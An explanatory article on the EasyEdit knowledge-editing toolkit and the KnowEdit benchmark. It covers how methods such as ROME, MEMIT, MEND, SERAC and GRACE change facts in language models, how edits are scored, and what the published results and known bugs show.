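# EasyEdit and KnowEdit: a toolkit and benchmark for editing what language models know

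## How knowledge editing works and how to run an edit in EasyEdit

EasyEdit is an open-source Python package for changing individual facts or behaviours in a trained language model. Ningyu Zhang's group at Zhejiang University builds and maintains it. The group launched the project on 25 March 2023 and released version 0.0.1 on 12 July, according to the EasyEdit README. Wang, Zhang and colleagues described the software that August in *EasyEdit* (2023), which was later accepted to the demonstration track of ACL 2024, a leading computational linguistics conference. The package has an MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of open-source projects.

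The editing methods in EasyEdit came from several research groups, each with its own code and input format, which made them hard to compare. They all try to avoid retraining, which is too expensive for correcting one outdated answer. According to *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), training the first LLaMA model took 21 days on 2,048 GPUs and cost more than $2.4 million. Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new examples, costs far less. But *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, so that unrelated answers change while paraphrases of the corrected question still get the old answer.

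### What an edit should change

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, means changing a trained model's outputs for a chosen fact or behaviour without retraining the model or altering its other outputs. The user supplies an edit descriptor xₑ, the prompt whose answer should change, and a target yₑ, the new answer.

One prompt is rarely all that should change. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define the editing scope as the set of all inputs whose correct answer changes because of the edit. Their example has the descriptor "Who is the UK PM?" and the target "Boris Johnson". Rephrasings of the question fall inside the scope, and so do questions about which country Johnson leads or whether Theresa May is still prime minister. If f is the original model and f′ the edited one, EasyEdit's developers write the goal as a formula with two cases:

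f′(x) = yₑ, if x is inside the editing scope
f′(x) = f(x), if x is outside it

Taken literally, the first line only works for paraphrases. "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" is inside the scope, but the right answer is "false", not "Boris Johnson". Mitchell and colleagues built a test set with questions of this kind, along with similar-looking questions that fall just outside the scope. For example, an edit to the class of one warship, the USS Lawrence, should not change the answer to an almost identical question about the USS Sumner. An editor therefore has to determine both where the answer should change and what it should change to, and methods differ a good deal in how they handle each.

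### Editors that leave the original weights alone

SERAC, the method that Mitchell and colleagues proposed alongside that definition, uses a separate small network for each of the two jobs. It stores edits in a list outside the model. A scope classifier scores each question against every edit on the list. If the best score reaches 0.5, the second network, called the "counterfactual model", receives the question together with the matching edit and produces the answer. Otherwise, the original model answers the question. The developer trains the two networks separately, on examples of inputs inside and outside the scope of known edits. Neither network needs access to the original model's weights, so one trained editor can serve several models. The drawback is that the small counterfactual model answers every question within the scope of an edit, and it may lack background facts that the large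 model has.

IKE, short for in-context knowledge editing, makes the edit entirely in the prompt. Simply stating the new fact is often enough to change the model's answer, but it also changes answers that should stay the same. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore puts worked demonstrations before the question. Some repeat a new fact ("copy"), some apply it to a paraphrase ("update"), and some keep the old answer to an unrelated question ("retain"). A retriever picks the demonstrations most similar to the fact being edited and places the closest match last.

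On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a prompt containing only the new fact scored 37.9 out of 100 on neighbouring facts that should stay the same. With 32 demonstrations, the score rose to 77.0, close to the 78.5 of ROME, a method that rewrites weights. However, every query then needs a long prompt, and the edit disappears without it. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) looks for a much shorter text with the same effect.

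GRACE works inside the network. Hartvigsen and colleagues attach a codebook to one layer, and each entry in it has three parts:

- a key, which is the activation that reached the layer when the model made its mistake
- a value, which is a vector to pass on in place of the layer's normal output
- a radius around the key

If a new input produces an activation within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE substitutes the stored value. Otherwise, the layer runs unchanged. GRACE finds the value by gradient descent, using 100 steps in the GRACE paper's experiments. When a new edit lands close to an existing entry with the same answer, GRACE widens that entry's radius. When the answers differ, it adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. Edits can therefore share entries, and 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model took only 137 entries. The starting radius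 matters a lot because a larger one catches more paraphrases but also more unrelated questions.

*WISE* (2024), from the Zhejiang group, stores edits in a side memory and uses the strength of an internal activation to send only relevant queries there.

### Editors that rewrite weights

MEND learns to turn the fine-tuning gradient, the change that ordinary training would make, into a better update. A network that did this directly would be enormous, because the gradient of a 10,000 by 10,000 weight matrix has 100 million entries. MEND avoids this by using the fact that, for each token of the edit example, the gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal at its output. Its networks transform these into two new vectors, and the editor subtracts their product, times a learned step size, from the weights.

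The networks learn this from a training set of edits. Their loss rewards the new answer on a related prompt and penalises any shift in the model's predictions on an unrelated one. Training takes less than a day on a single GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters, and after that each edit is a single quick step.

ROME needs no such training because it relies on a theory of where the model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for that location with a method called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, and then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage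 points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came through the MLP layers, the feed-forward parts of the transformer blocks.

There is some doubt about what such traces locate. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, found that they tend to pick out the area tied to the subject, not the whole fact. ROME's update works as algebra either way. It treats one matrix W in an MLP layer as a lookup table, in which a vector standing for a subject (the key) goes in and a vector standing for its properties (the value) comes out. To store a new pair, Meng and colleagues replace W with

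W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The symbols mean the following:

- W is the second of the MLP layer's two matrices, and W′ is the same matrix after the edit.
- k is the key. It is the vector that enters W at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name.
- v is the value. Gradient descent searches for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, while a penalty keeps its predictions after "[subject] is a" close to what they were.
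- C summarises the keys already in use. In theory it is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are all the stored keys. In practice Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- Λ is the correction. Its top half, v − Wk, is the gap between the output wanted and the present one. Its bottom half is a single number that scales the correction so that W′k comes out as exactly v.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that Λ times that row is a full matrix. It has rank one, which gives the method its name (Rank-One Model Editing).

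As a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so W leaves every key unchanged before the edit. The edit should send k = (1, 0) to v = (0, 1). Here v − Wk is (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). Adding Λkᵀ to W gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The edited key (1, 0) now maps to (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still maps to (0, 1) because it doesn't overlap with k. A third key, (0.6, 0.8), partly overlaps with k, so the edit unintentionally changes its output from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). The edit shifts the output for any key q by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, which is 0.6 for this third key. The output stays the same only if (C⁻¹k)ᵀq is zero. The matrix C⁻¹ helps by turning the update away from directions that existing keys use heavily, but it can't remove every overlap, so an edit to one subject can still affect another.

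ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands together. Its change to a matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds all the new keys side by side, R holds the gap for each of them, and C₀ plays the part of C, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly the old associations count. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME forces the new fact to hold exactly, while MEMIT looks for the best least-squares compromise between old and new. In the toy case, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT's formula would move the edited key only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5).

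MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. It first finds the hidden state at the last of these layers that would produce the new answer. Then it edits the layers in order, closing part of the remaining gap to that state at each one and recomputing the activations before the next. On GPT-J, after MEMIT edited 10,000 real facts, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts, compared with 21.0% after ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row.

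Two newer editors are designed for long runs of edits. *AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts the weight change to the null space of the keys to be preserved, so the change has no effect on those keys. UltraEdit, which the Zhejiang group announced in June 2025, keeps updating its normalisation statistics across rounds of edits. Its developers report making 20,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter model in five minutes.

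### Running an edit

EasyEdit splits knowledge editing into five parts. The Editor converts the user's request into the form the chosen model needs. The Method is the editing algorithm. EasyEdit calls every algorithm through the same function, `apply_to_model`, which takes a request and returns an edited model. Hparams holds the settings, such as which model to load and which layers to change. The Trainer trains the extra networks that MEND and SERAC need. Evaluate tests the model before and after the edit and returns the scores.

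Wang and colleagues demonstrate the package by using MEND to change a model's answer about the US president. In slightly shortened form, the program looks like this:

```python
from easyeditor import BaseEditor, MENDHyperParams

settings = MENDHyperParams.from_hparams("./hparams/MEND/gpt2-xl")
editor = BaseEditor.from_hparams(settings)

result = editor.edit(
    target_new=["Joe Biden"],
    prompts=["Q: The president of the US is? A:"],
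    sequential_edit=False,
)
```

The result contains the scores and the edited model. To try another method, the user loads that method's settings class and file, and the rest stays nearly the same. To try another model, the user points to a different settings file. (The paper's text describes this as an edit to LLaMA, although its code loads the file for GPT-2 XL.)

Before editing with MEND, the user must train its networks by running the Trainer on one of the supplied datasets, then enter the location of the saved networks in the settings file. The short program does not show this step. ROME and MEMIT don't need it, but they do need a choice of layer. EasyEdit provides defaults, so the user doesn't have to run causal tracing. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, ROME changes layer 5 and MEMIT changes layers 4 to 8. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tested edits to moral judgements, used EasyEdit's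 default layer for ROME.

The user also has to decide what happens between edits. In single editing, the program makes one edit, tests it and reloads the original weights. Batch editing does the same with a group of facts edited at once. In sequential editing, each edit starts from the model the previous one left behind, and testing comes at the end. In the current version, the `sequential_edit` switch selects between single and sequential editing. Single editing is the right choice for comparing methods, but sequential editing is a more realistic test because a model in actual use would need its corrections to last. It is also much harder for many methods.

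According to the README, EasyEdit can undo one edit in the middle of a sequence only with GRACE. The developers announced this rollback feature in March 2024 and said other methods would follow, but the June 2026 README still lists only GRACE. The way the methods store edits may explain this. A GRACE edit is an entry in a codebook, which can be deleted. ROME writes all its edits into the same matrix and computes each one from the weights the earlier ones produced, so subtracting an early edit would disturb any later one whose key overlaps with it.

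### Costs and choice of method

Wang and colleagues timed ten edits on LLaMA-7B and recorded the GPU memory each method used. The times leave out any training beforehand.

| Method | Where the edit sits | Training first | Batches | Ten edits | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | separate small model | yes | yes | 8.46 s | 42 GB |
| IKE | prompt | yes | no | 4.57 s | 52 GB |
| GRACE | codebook at one layer | no | no | 142.68 s | 28 GB |
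| MEND | MLP weights | yes | yes | 6.39 s | 46 GB |
| ROME | MLP weights | no | no | 187.90 s | 31 GB |
| MEMIT | MLP weights | no | yes | 169.28 s | 33 GB |

(The "yes" for IKE is a little odd for a method without weight changes. It probably refers to encoding the store of demonstrations.)

According to the README, an edit takes "around 5 seconds". MEND is faster than that, at about 0.6 seconds per edit, but ROME takes nearly 19. However, MEND has to be trained before it can make edits. If the training took a full day, a user would have to make roughly 4,800 edits before MEND took less total time than ROME, and a different base model would need new training. For a handful of corrections, ROME is quicker overall, and it fits on a smaller GPU.

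Wang and colleagues sort the methods into three families. The memory-based methods, SERAC, IKE and GRACE, suit someone who wants to keep the original model intact, and IKE works even on a model whose weights you can't access. But something extra has to run alongside the model for as long as the edit should last. Memory-based edits can also apply too narrowly. On Llama 2, GRACE gave the new answer to 99.22% of the edited prompts but to only 0.43% of paraphrases. The meta-learning family, which includes MEND, suits frequent edits to one model. The third family, "locate-then-edit", includes ROME and MEMIT. These methods need no training set of edits and produce an ordinary model of the same size, which runs at the same speed and needs no special software. Their weakness is the leak shown in the toy example, which can add up over many edits.

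The choice of method may depend first on which ones EasyEdit supports for the model being edited. The June 2026 README lists 19 methods and eight model families: T5, GPT (GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-Neo), LLaMA, Baichuan, ChatGLM, InternLM, Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning, IKE and MEND cover all eight. ROME and MEMIT cover everything except T5, and SERAC covers T5, GPT and LLaMA. GRACE and AlphaEdit cover only GPT and LLaMA. WISE covers GPT, LLaMA, Baichuan and Qwen, while UltraEdit covers GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral. There are few options for closed models. *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, the README's 2024 edition, describes editing GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which returns the name of a new model but no weights.

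A tick in that table doesn't guarantee that a method works well. *CounterMoral* planned to include MEND but dropped it after unexpectedly poor results, which it attributed to a likely programming error in the editing library. EasyEdit's developers have also corrected bugs in the ROME and MEMIT code that had affected published scores. If EasyEdit gives a surprisingly bad result, it is worth checking the implementation before blaming the method.

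## Scoring an edit with the KnowEdit benchmark

A fair comparison of editors requires a common interface, the same edits and the same test questions. Zhang and colleagues built the KnowEdit benchmark to provide the edits and questions. They released it in January 2024 and published corrected results that November. KnowEdit combines six older datasets, which the group cleaned up and divided into new training and test sets. The training sets are for editors that need them, such as MEND and SERAC.

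### Three tasks and six datasets

KnowEdit covers three tasks. Insertion adds a fact the model doesn't know, modification changes an answer it already gives, and erasure stops it from giving an answer.

| Dataset | Task | Training cases | Test cases | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData_recent | insertion | 570 | 1,266 | Messi's World Cup wins go from 0 to 1 |
| ZsRE | modification | 10,000 | 1,230 | Watts Humphrey's university becomes the University of Michigan |
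| WikiBio | modification | 592 | 1,392 | a sentence from Wikipedia replaces a false one in a biography |
| WikiData_counterfact | modification | 1,455 | 885 | the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome |
| ConvSent | modification | 14,390 | 800 | the model's opinion of bananas becomes positive |
| Sanitation | erasure | 80 | 80 | "What is John Smith's address?" gets the answer "I don't know" |

The Messi and Humphrey examples come from the EasyEdit README, and the Eiffel Tower one is made up. The README lists 1,301 test cases for ZsRE and the paper lists 1,230, so anyone comparing ZsRE results should check which version they have.

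WikiData_recent holds facts that were added to Wikidata, a public database, after July 2022. It is a valid test of insertion only for models trained before then. A current model's training data probably includes Messi's World Cup win, so the model could give the "new" answer without any edit.

The four modification datasets differ a lot. ZsRE consists of short factual questions. WikiBio starts from 238 biographies written by GPT-3, in which researchers marked the false sentences. The target of each edit is a whole sentence rather than a name or a place. WikiData_counterfact gives false facts about popular subjects, those with the most viewed Wikipedia pages, because an edit can only modify a fact that the model already knew. (CounterFact, released with ROME, is a different dataset.) In ConvSent, the edit should make the model express a positive or negative feeling about one topic without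 changing its replies on other topics.

Sanitation deals with private information. With only 80 test cases, each one is worth 1.25 percentage points, so small differences between editors mean little.

### What the scores measure

Edit success covers both reliability and generalization. The edited model has to give the new answer to the original prompt and to paraphrases of it. Over N such prompts,

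edit success = (1/N) Σ 1[argmaxᵧ f′(y | x) = y*]

Here f′(y | x) is the probability that the edited model gives answer y to prompt x, argmax picks the most probable answer, and y* is the target. The square bracket counts as 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. (Zhang and colleagues leave out the 1/N, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, include it, and a percentage needs it.)

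Researchers who use CounterFact usually set an easier test, checking only whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one, as described in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). Suppose the edited model gives the new answer a probability of 2%, the old answer 1% and some third answer 40%. The edit passes this test but fails under KnowEdit's formula, because the model would give the third answer. EasyEdit's scoring was lenient in another way, since by default it used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer as it predicts each next word.

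Portability applies the same formula to questions about the consequences of an edit. There are three kinds:

- Alias questions call the subject by another name.
- Reasoning questions combine the new fact with another one. If an edit changes the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the model should also name a different First Lady.
- Logical generalization questions ask about facts that have to change along with the edited one, such as the reverse relation. If an edit makes B the spouse of A, then A should become the spouse of B.

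EasyEdit reports the average of the sub-scores. An editor with 90 on aliases, 30 on reasoning and 60 on reversed facts would get a portability of 60, and a reader who saw only that number wouldn't know that the model failed most of the reasoning questions.

Locality is the share of unrelated prompts, M in all, on which the edited model f′ gives the same answer as the original model f:

locality = (1/M) Σ 1[f′(x) = f(x)]

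The edited model gets the point only if it gives the same answer as the original model about a fact the edit wasn't meant to change, even if that answer was wrong. Some of the prompts are deliberately close to the edit. If an edit adds a fourth child to someone's family, the model should still name the other three, and if an edit changes a person's employer, the model should still give the same birthplace.

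The code gives partial credit. In the README's example, the model outputs the tokens 29, 234 and 334 before the edit and 29, 234 and 333 after it, where each number stands for a piece of text. Two of the three tokens match, so locality is 66.67, whereas the formula above would give zero. The partial score can be too high, because the one token that changed may be the one that mattered, such as the last digits of a year.

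Fluency is a check for repetitive text. It uses the entropies of word pairs and triples, which are high when a text contains many different ones and low when it keeps using the same few. With the weights that Liu and colleagues give,

fluency = (2/3)H₂ + (4/3)H₃, where Hₙ = −Σ gₙ(k) log₂ gₙ(k)

and gₙ(k) is the share of all n-word sequences in the text that are sequence k. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign on the second term, which must be a slip because it would reward repetition.) A reply that repeats a single word has an entropy of zero, while eight different word pairs used once each give H₂ = 3. The published scores are in the hundreds, so the code evidently multiplies the result by a constant. A fluent answer can still be wrong or meaningless, since the formula only counts words.

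ConvSent needs its own scores because an opinion has no single correct wording. An edit succeeds there if the reply has the right sentiment and is about the right topic. Locality is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved:

locality on ConvSent = Σ f(y | x) log [f(y | x) / f′(y | x)]

A value of zero means that nothing has moved, so lower is better. On the other five datasets, higher is better.

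### Results on Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues tested eight editors on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a model from 2023. The results are now dated, and the ranking may not carry over to other models. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) gives WISE a combined CounterFact score of 0.70 on GPT-J but 0.95 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The table has the corrected figures for one factual dataset and for erasure.

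| Editor | WikiData_recent: edit success | Portability | Locality | Fluency | Sanitation: edit success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 98.68 | 63.52 | 100.00 | 553.19 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| ICE | 60.74 | 36.93 | 33.34 | 531.01 | 72.50 | 56.58 |
| AdaLoRA | 100.00 | 64.69 | 56.42 | 579.57 | 2.50 | 65.50 |
| MEND | 95.75 | 55.88 | 94.76 | 557.11 | 0.00 | 5.29 |
| ROME | 97.18 | 55.25 | 54.77 | 579.66 | 85.00 | 50.31 |
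| MEMIT | 97.05 | 56.37 | 52.15 | 573.89 | 48.75 | 67.47 |
| FT-L | 55.75 | 40.86 | 43.70 | 529.24 | 0.00 | 14.78 |
| FT-M | 100.00 | 65.44 | 64.33 | 574.32 | 75.00 | 47.07 |

ICE puts "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. AdaLoRA trains small matrices added to the model. FT-L and FT-M are two kinds of fine-tuning.

On WikiData_recent, six of the eight editors score above 95 on edit success, so locality separates them better. ROME and MEND have almost the same edit success and portability, but ROME changed nearly half of the output that should have stayed the same, while MEND changed only about 5%. MEND's training penalizes such changes, which probably explains much of the gap.

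Portability was low for every method. Even the best editor, FT-M, got only about two thirds of the consequences right on this dataset. The highest portability in the results is SERAC's 76.07, on WikiData_counterfact.

The editors did worse at erasure. ROME scored 85%, meaning the model said "I don't know" to 68 of the 80 private questions, but ROME also changed about half of the output on questions the model should have kept answering as before. No editor erased more than half of the answers while keeping locality above 60. The test is also a fairly weak measure of privacy, because it checks whether the model declines to answer, which doesn't prove that the address is gone from the weights.

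On ConvSent, no editor got above 63% edit success. ROME scored 45.79 with a divergence of 0.00, which may mean the edit did very little. Without a score for the unedited model, it is hard to tell.

### Why locality alone rewards doing nothing

An editor that doesn't change the model gets a locality score of 100%, because f′ and f are then the same model. SERAC's result on Sanitation fits this pattern, with no answers erased and a locality of 100.

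*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with questions from 25 fields, also reports scores for unedited models. They all had a locality of 100, but their reliability was only 29.69 to 43.68. Averaging the scores doesn't fully solve the problem. The unedited Llama 3.1 averaged 65.16 across reliability, generality and locality, not far below the 68.71 it averaged after edits with T-Patcher, a method that adds neurons to the network.

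A harmonic mean is better than an ordinary average here because one score near zero pulls the whole result down. On Sanitation, SERAC's ordinary average of edit success and locality is 50, but its harmonic mean is zero. ROME's harmonic mean is about 63.

A user can also test an unedited model by accident. Singh points out that any text generated after a single edit with `sequential_edit=False` comes from the restored original weights. The test would then show excellent locality but a lack of edit success.

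Singh also describes the opposite problem, in which a test contains only questions to which an edit applies and so rewards an editor that always applies its edits. Singh tried every available action on 1,689 questions from three datasets, and declining to use an edit was never the only correct choice. When Singh removed the relevant edit for half of the sample, deciding perfectly when to use an edit became worth 4.2 percentage points. KnowEdit should be less exposed to this problem, because its locality questions penalise an edit that changes answers it should not.

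A method's locality score depends on which questions are used to test it. ROME scored 99.63 for locality on ZsRE in the 2023 EasyEdit paper, but 53.67 on KnowEdit's version of ZsRE. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues collected new locality questions for KnowEdit and also used the chat version of Llama 2. The new questions are probably the main reason for the drop. SERAC's score fell even further, from 100 to 30.23.

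### Did editing beat fine-tuning?

In 2023, Wang and colleagues concluded from a test on ZsRE with Llama 2 that knowledge editing "surpasses traditional fine-tuning in terms of reliability and generalization". Fine-tuning scored 56.94 on reliability and 52.02 on generalization, while MEND scored 94.24 and 90.27, and ROME scored 92.45 and 87.04. The claim didn't hold for every editor. KN, which changes individual neurons, scored only 28.95 and 28.43, and GRACE almost never generalized to paraphrases.

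The larger problem was the baseline. The fine-tuning in that test was FT-L, a version from the ROME paper that trains a single MLP layer and limits how far any one weight can move. It also has an odd training objective. For a prompt x and a target made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, FT-L minimises

−Σ log p(yᵢ | x)

so it tries to make every token of the answer likely immediately after the prompt. If the target is "University of Michigan", and each word is one token, then "University", "of" and "Michigan" all compete to be the next word. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the best that FT-L can do is to give each of them a third. It never learns that "of" should follow "University".

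FT-M trains the same layer but minimises

−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

which is the normal way to train a language model. Each token of the answer is predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it. The prompt itself doesn't count towards the loss. EasyEdit added FT-M on 1 March 2024, after a user made the suggestion on GitHub.

On KnowEdit's version of ZsRE, the change raised edit success from 53.93 for FT-L to 99.98 for FT-M. FT-M also beat ROME on portability (60.31 to 52.63) and locality (89.78 to 53.67), although ROME's text was slightly more varied. Zhang and colleagues judged FT-M the best method overall, but this is a matter of judgement because KnowEdit has no overall score and SERAC had better locality on both WikiData datasets. However, SERAC needs training in advance, and it failed completely on Sanitation.

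So the 2023 claim was true of FT-L and most of the editors in that test, but it doesn't hold for fine-tuning in general. Tests by Chen and colleagues, who are outside the group, support this. Fine-tuning had a higher average score than ROME and AlphaEdit on all three models, though IKE and SERAC were better at applying the new fact to related questions.

Given these results, a new editor should have to beat FT-M. Some papers still use the weaker baseline, FT-L. *CounterMoral*, from March 2026, included it because it was EasyEdit's default. The results don't show that ordinary fine-tuning on a large dataset is a good way to correct one fact, since FT-M changes one layer for one target and EasyEdit treats it as another editing method.

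### The November 2024 correction

On 9 November 2024, the developers fixed a bug in the KnowEdit results with help from a user. Ten days later, they announced that they had fixed computational bugs affecting ROME and MEMIT in EasyEdit and improved the settings for AdaLoRA. They replaced the main results table in the KnowEdit paper and described the new results as better. Papers that copied figures for ROME or MEMIT from the first version may therefore understate how well those methods perform.

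The paper's text wasn't fully updated to match the new table. It still gives ROME 90% accuracy on Sanitation with a locality of 55.61%, while the table has 85.00 and 50.31, which are lower despite the general improvement in results. The text also describes FT-L as having better portability than ROME and MEMIT, but in the table FT-L is worse on all three datasets that test portability. Anyone quoting KnowEdit results should take them from the table. According to the README, users need to turn off half-precision arithmetic with `fp16: False` to reproduce the ROME results.

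### Use by other researchers

EasyEdit has a following among researchers. SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists 2,721 GitHub stars for it on an undated page from when the project was about two years old. Stars only measure interest, so papers that run the software are better evidence. In October 2025, Liu and colleagues used EasyEdit for every method they compared. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) used it in January 2026 to evaluate methods for long sequences of edits, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) built its experiments on the EasyEdit code in October.

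Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) built *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a graphical interface for trying EasyEdit's methods without writing code and seeing what happens inside the model. In one example, they used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany in GPT-2 XL. The edit worked, but "Germany" became the edited model's top candidate at layer 24, whereas "South Africa" didn't enter the original model's top ten until layer 39. The model evidently recalled the new fact differently from the old one, which an edit success score can't show.

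KnowEdit seems to have spread less widely than the toolkit. Liu and colleagues used two of its datasets and all four of its scores. *ALOE* (2026) includes KnowEdit in its tests but requires exact matches, so its results can't be compared with those in the original table. *DOW-KE* (2026) takes its scoring from AlphaEdit's code instead, and describes CounterFact and ZsRE as "two of the most influential benchmarks for model editing".

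Readers therefore can't tell which test was used from the name EasyEdit on a results table. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, reports "standard EasyEdit metrics" for GPT-2 XL on CounterFact. These are efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores and their harmonic mean, without portability or fluency. ROME scores 98, 77 and 85 on the first three. Picozzi warns that the comparison isn't a controlled ranking, because the methods worked under different conditions.

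Picozzi's own method shows how much the definition matters. It scored 100 on neighbouring facts under those metrics, but 81.5 under a second test that used a larger sample and compared the probabilities of the old and new answers. The unedited model scored only 81.6 on the second test, so the lower score was not a sign of damage. Using WISE on GPT-J, Singh found that EasyEdit's own check counted 141 of 147 edits as successful, although the new answer appeared in the generated text for only 98.

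All of these are research uses. They don't show whether any company has put a model edited with EasyEdit into a product, although the licence would allow it.

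## Testing an edited model for side effects

An edited model can give the new answer and still fail to reason with it, lose earlier edits or get worse at unrelated tasks. The Zhejiang group tested for these problems before it built KnowEdit. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared editing methods on GPT-J using several kinds of question that KnowEdit later adopted.

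### Early tests on GPT-J

The "one-hop" questions used by Yao and colleagues are reasoning questions of the kind that fall under portability in KnowEdit. For example, after an edit that changes where Watts Humphrey studied to the University of Michigan, the model should say that he lived in Ann Arbor as a student. They kept only questions where the model already knew the linking fact (here, where the university is), so a wrong answer isn't simply due to the model not knowing that fact.

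Three other tests check for damage from the edit. The first uses questions about other facts on the same subject. The second puts the edited statement before an unrelated prompt to see whether the model wrongly repeats the new answer. For example, after an edit that makes Grant Hill a soccer player, a prompt that mentions this and then asks for Magic Johnson's sport should still get "basketball". The third uses commonsense tasks.

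| Editor | One-hop | Reversed fact | Same subject, other facts | Edited statement placed first | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 1.34 | 8.05 | 12.88 | 9.48 | 49.56 |
| SERAC | 5.53 | 1.30 | 99.50 | 39.18 | 74.84 |
| MEND | 11.34 | 0.00 | 73.50 | 32.96 | 48.86 |
| ROME | 50.91 | 46.42 | 78.94 | 50.35 | 52.12 |
| MEMIT | 52.74 | 47.67 | 86.78 | 60.47 | 74.62 |
| IKE | 55.38 | 92.96 | 84.13 | 66.04 | 75.33 |

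ROME correctly answered 50.91% of the one-hop questions and SERAC 5.53%, although SERAC gave the new answer to about 90% of the edited prompts themselves. Yao and colleagues attribute SERAC's low score to its classifier and its small second model. In the later KnowEdit results on Llama 2, however, SERAC had better portability than ROME on all three datasets that test it.

Most of these methods performed worse after many sequential edits. ROME still worked well after 10 edits but had degraded by 100, while MEND was already much worse at 10. MEMIT declined past 100, though less sharply than ROME. SERAC, which does not change the original weights, stayed fairly stable.

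ROME can also fail on the first edit. After ROME edited OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, the model gave the new answer to only 22.23% of the edited ZsRE prompts. ROME's formula needs the inverse of the matrix C, and for this model the matrix has no inverse. A least-squares approximation didn't help much. ROME scored 99.34% on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, so size wasn't the cause. ROME's locality score on OPT-13B was 99.74%, another case where locality was high even though most edits failed.

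### The KnowEdit paper's own checks

Zhang and colleagues made five edits in a row to the chat version of Llama 2, then ran six general benchmarks. With MEND, ROME, MEMIT and AdaLoRA, no score moved by more than 0.8 points, but FT-L cut the score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 45.39 to 34.60. The researchers concluded that five edits cause little disruption.

One of the six benchmarks, MMLU, can't show that an ability survived editing, because the unedited model already scored far below chance. It scored 6.87 on this multiple-choice exam, where guessing among the four options would give about 25. The test probably extracted the model's answers incorrectly.

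Five edits is also very few. When Zhang and colleagues made 1,000 edits mixed from three datasets, FT-L, ROME and AdaLoRA all dropped dramatically on every measure, although AdaLoRA had held up for about 100 edits. One explanation they offer is that the editors change the same few layers for every fact. Another is that a method designed around the original weights no longer suits a model whose weights have changed.

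*Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding test of general ability. It tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on five sets of mathematics problems before and after editing. The model averaged 53.47% before editing. With ROME, the average fell to 50.73% after 10 edits and to zero after 100. With MEND, it fell to zero after 10 edits. With AlphaEdit, it was 53.12% after 100 edits.

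Zhang and colleagues also found that the choice of training data can affect an editor's locality. SERAC had a locality of 100 on WikiData_recent when trained on that dataset, but only 27.25 when trained on ZsRE. On ZsRE, its locality was 79.04 after training on WikiData_recent, but only 30.23 after training on ZsRE itself. So SERAC's poor locality on KnowEdit's version of ZsRE seems to come largely from the training data, and less from the new test questions.

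Their doubts about what causal tracing locates rest partly on three prompts about SMAP, a Japanese pop group. The prompts covered the country where the group formed, that country's language, and the type of group it was. If tracing found individual facts, the traces for country and language should have resembled each other more than either resembled the trace for group type. Instead, all three pointed to roughly the same place, around layer 5. If that place is tied to the group as a whole rather than to any one fact about it, an edit there may well disturb other things the model knows about the group.

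### Scoring answers the model writes by itself

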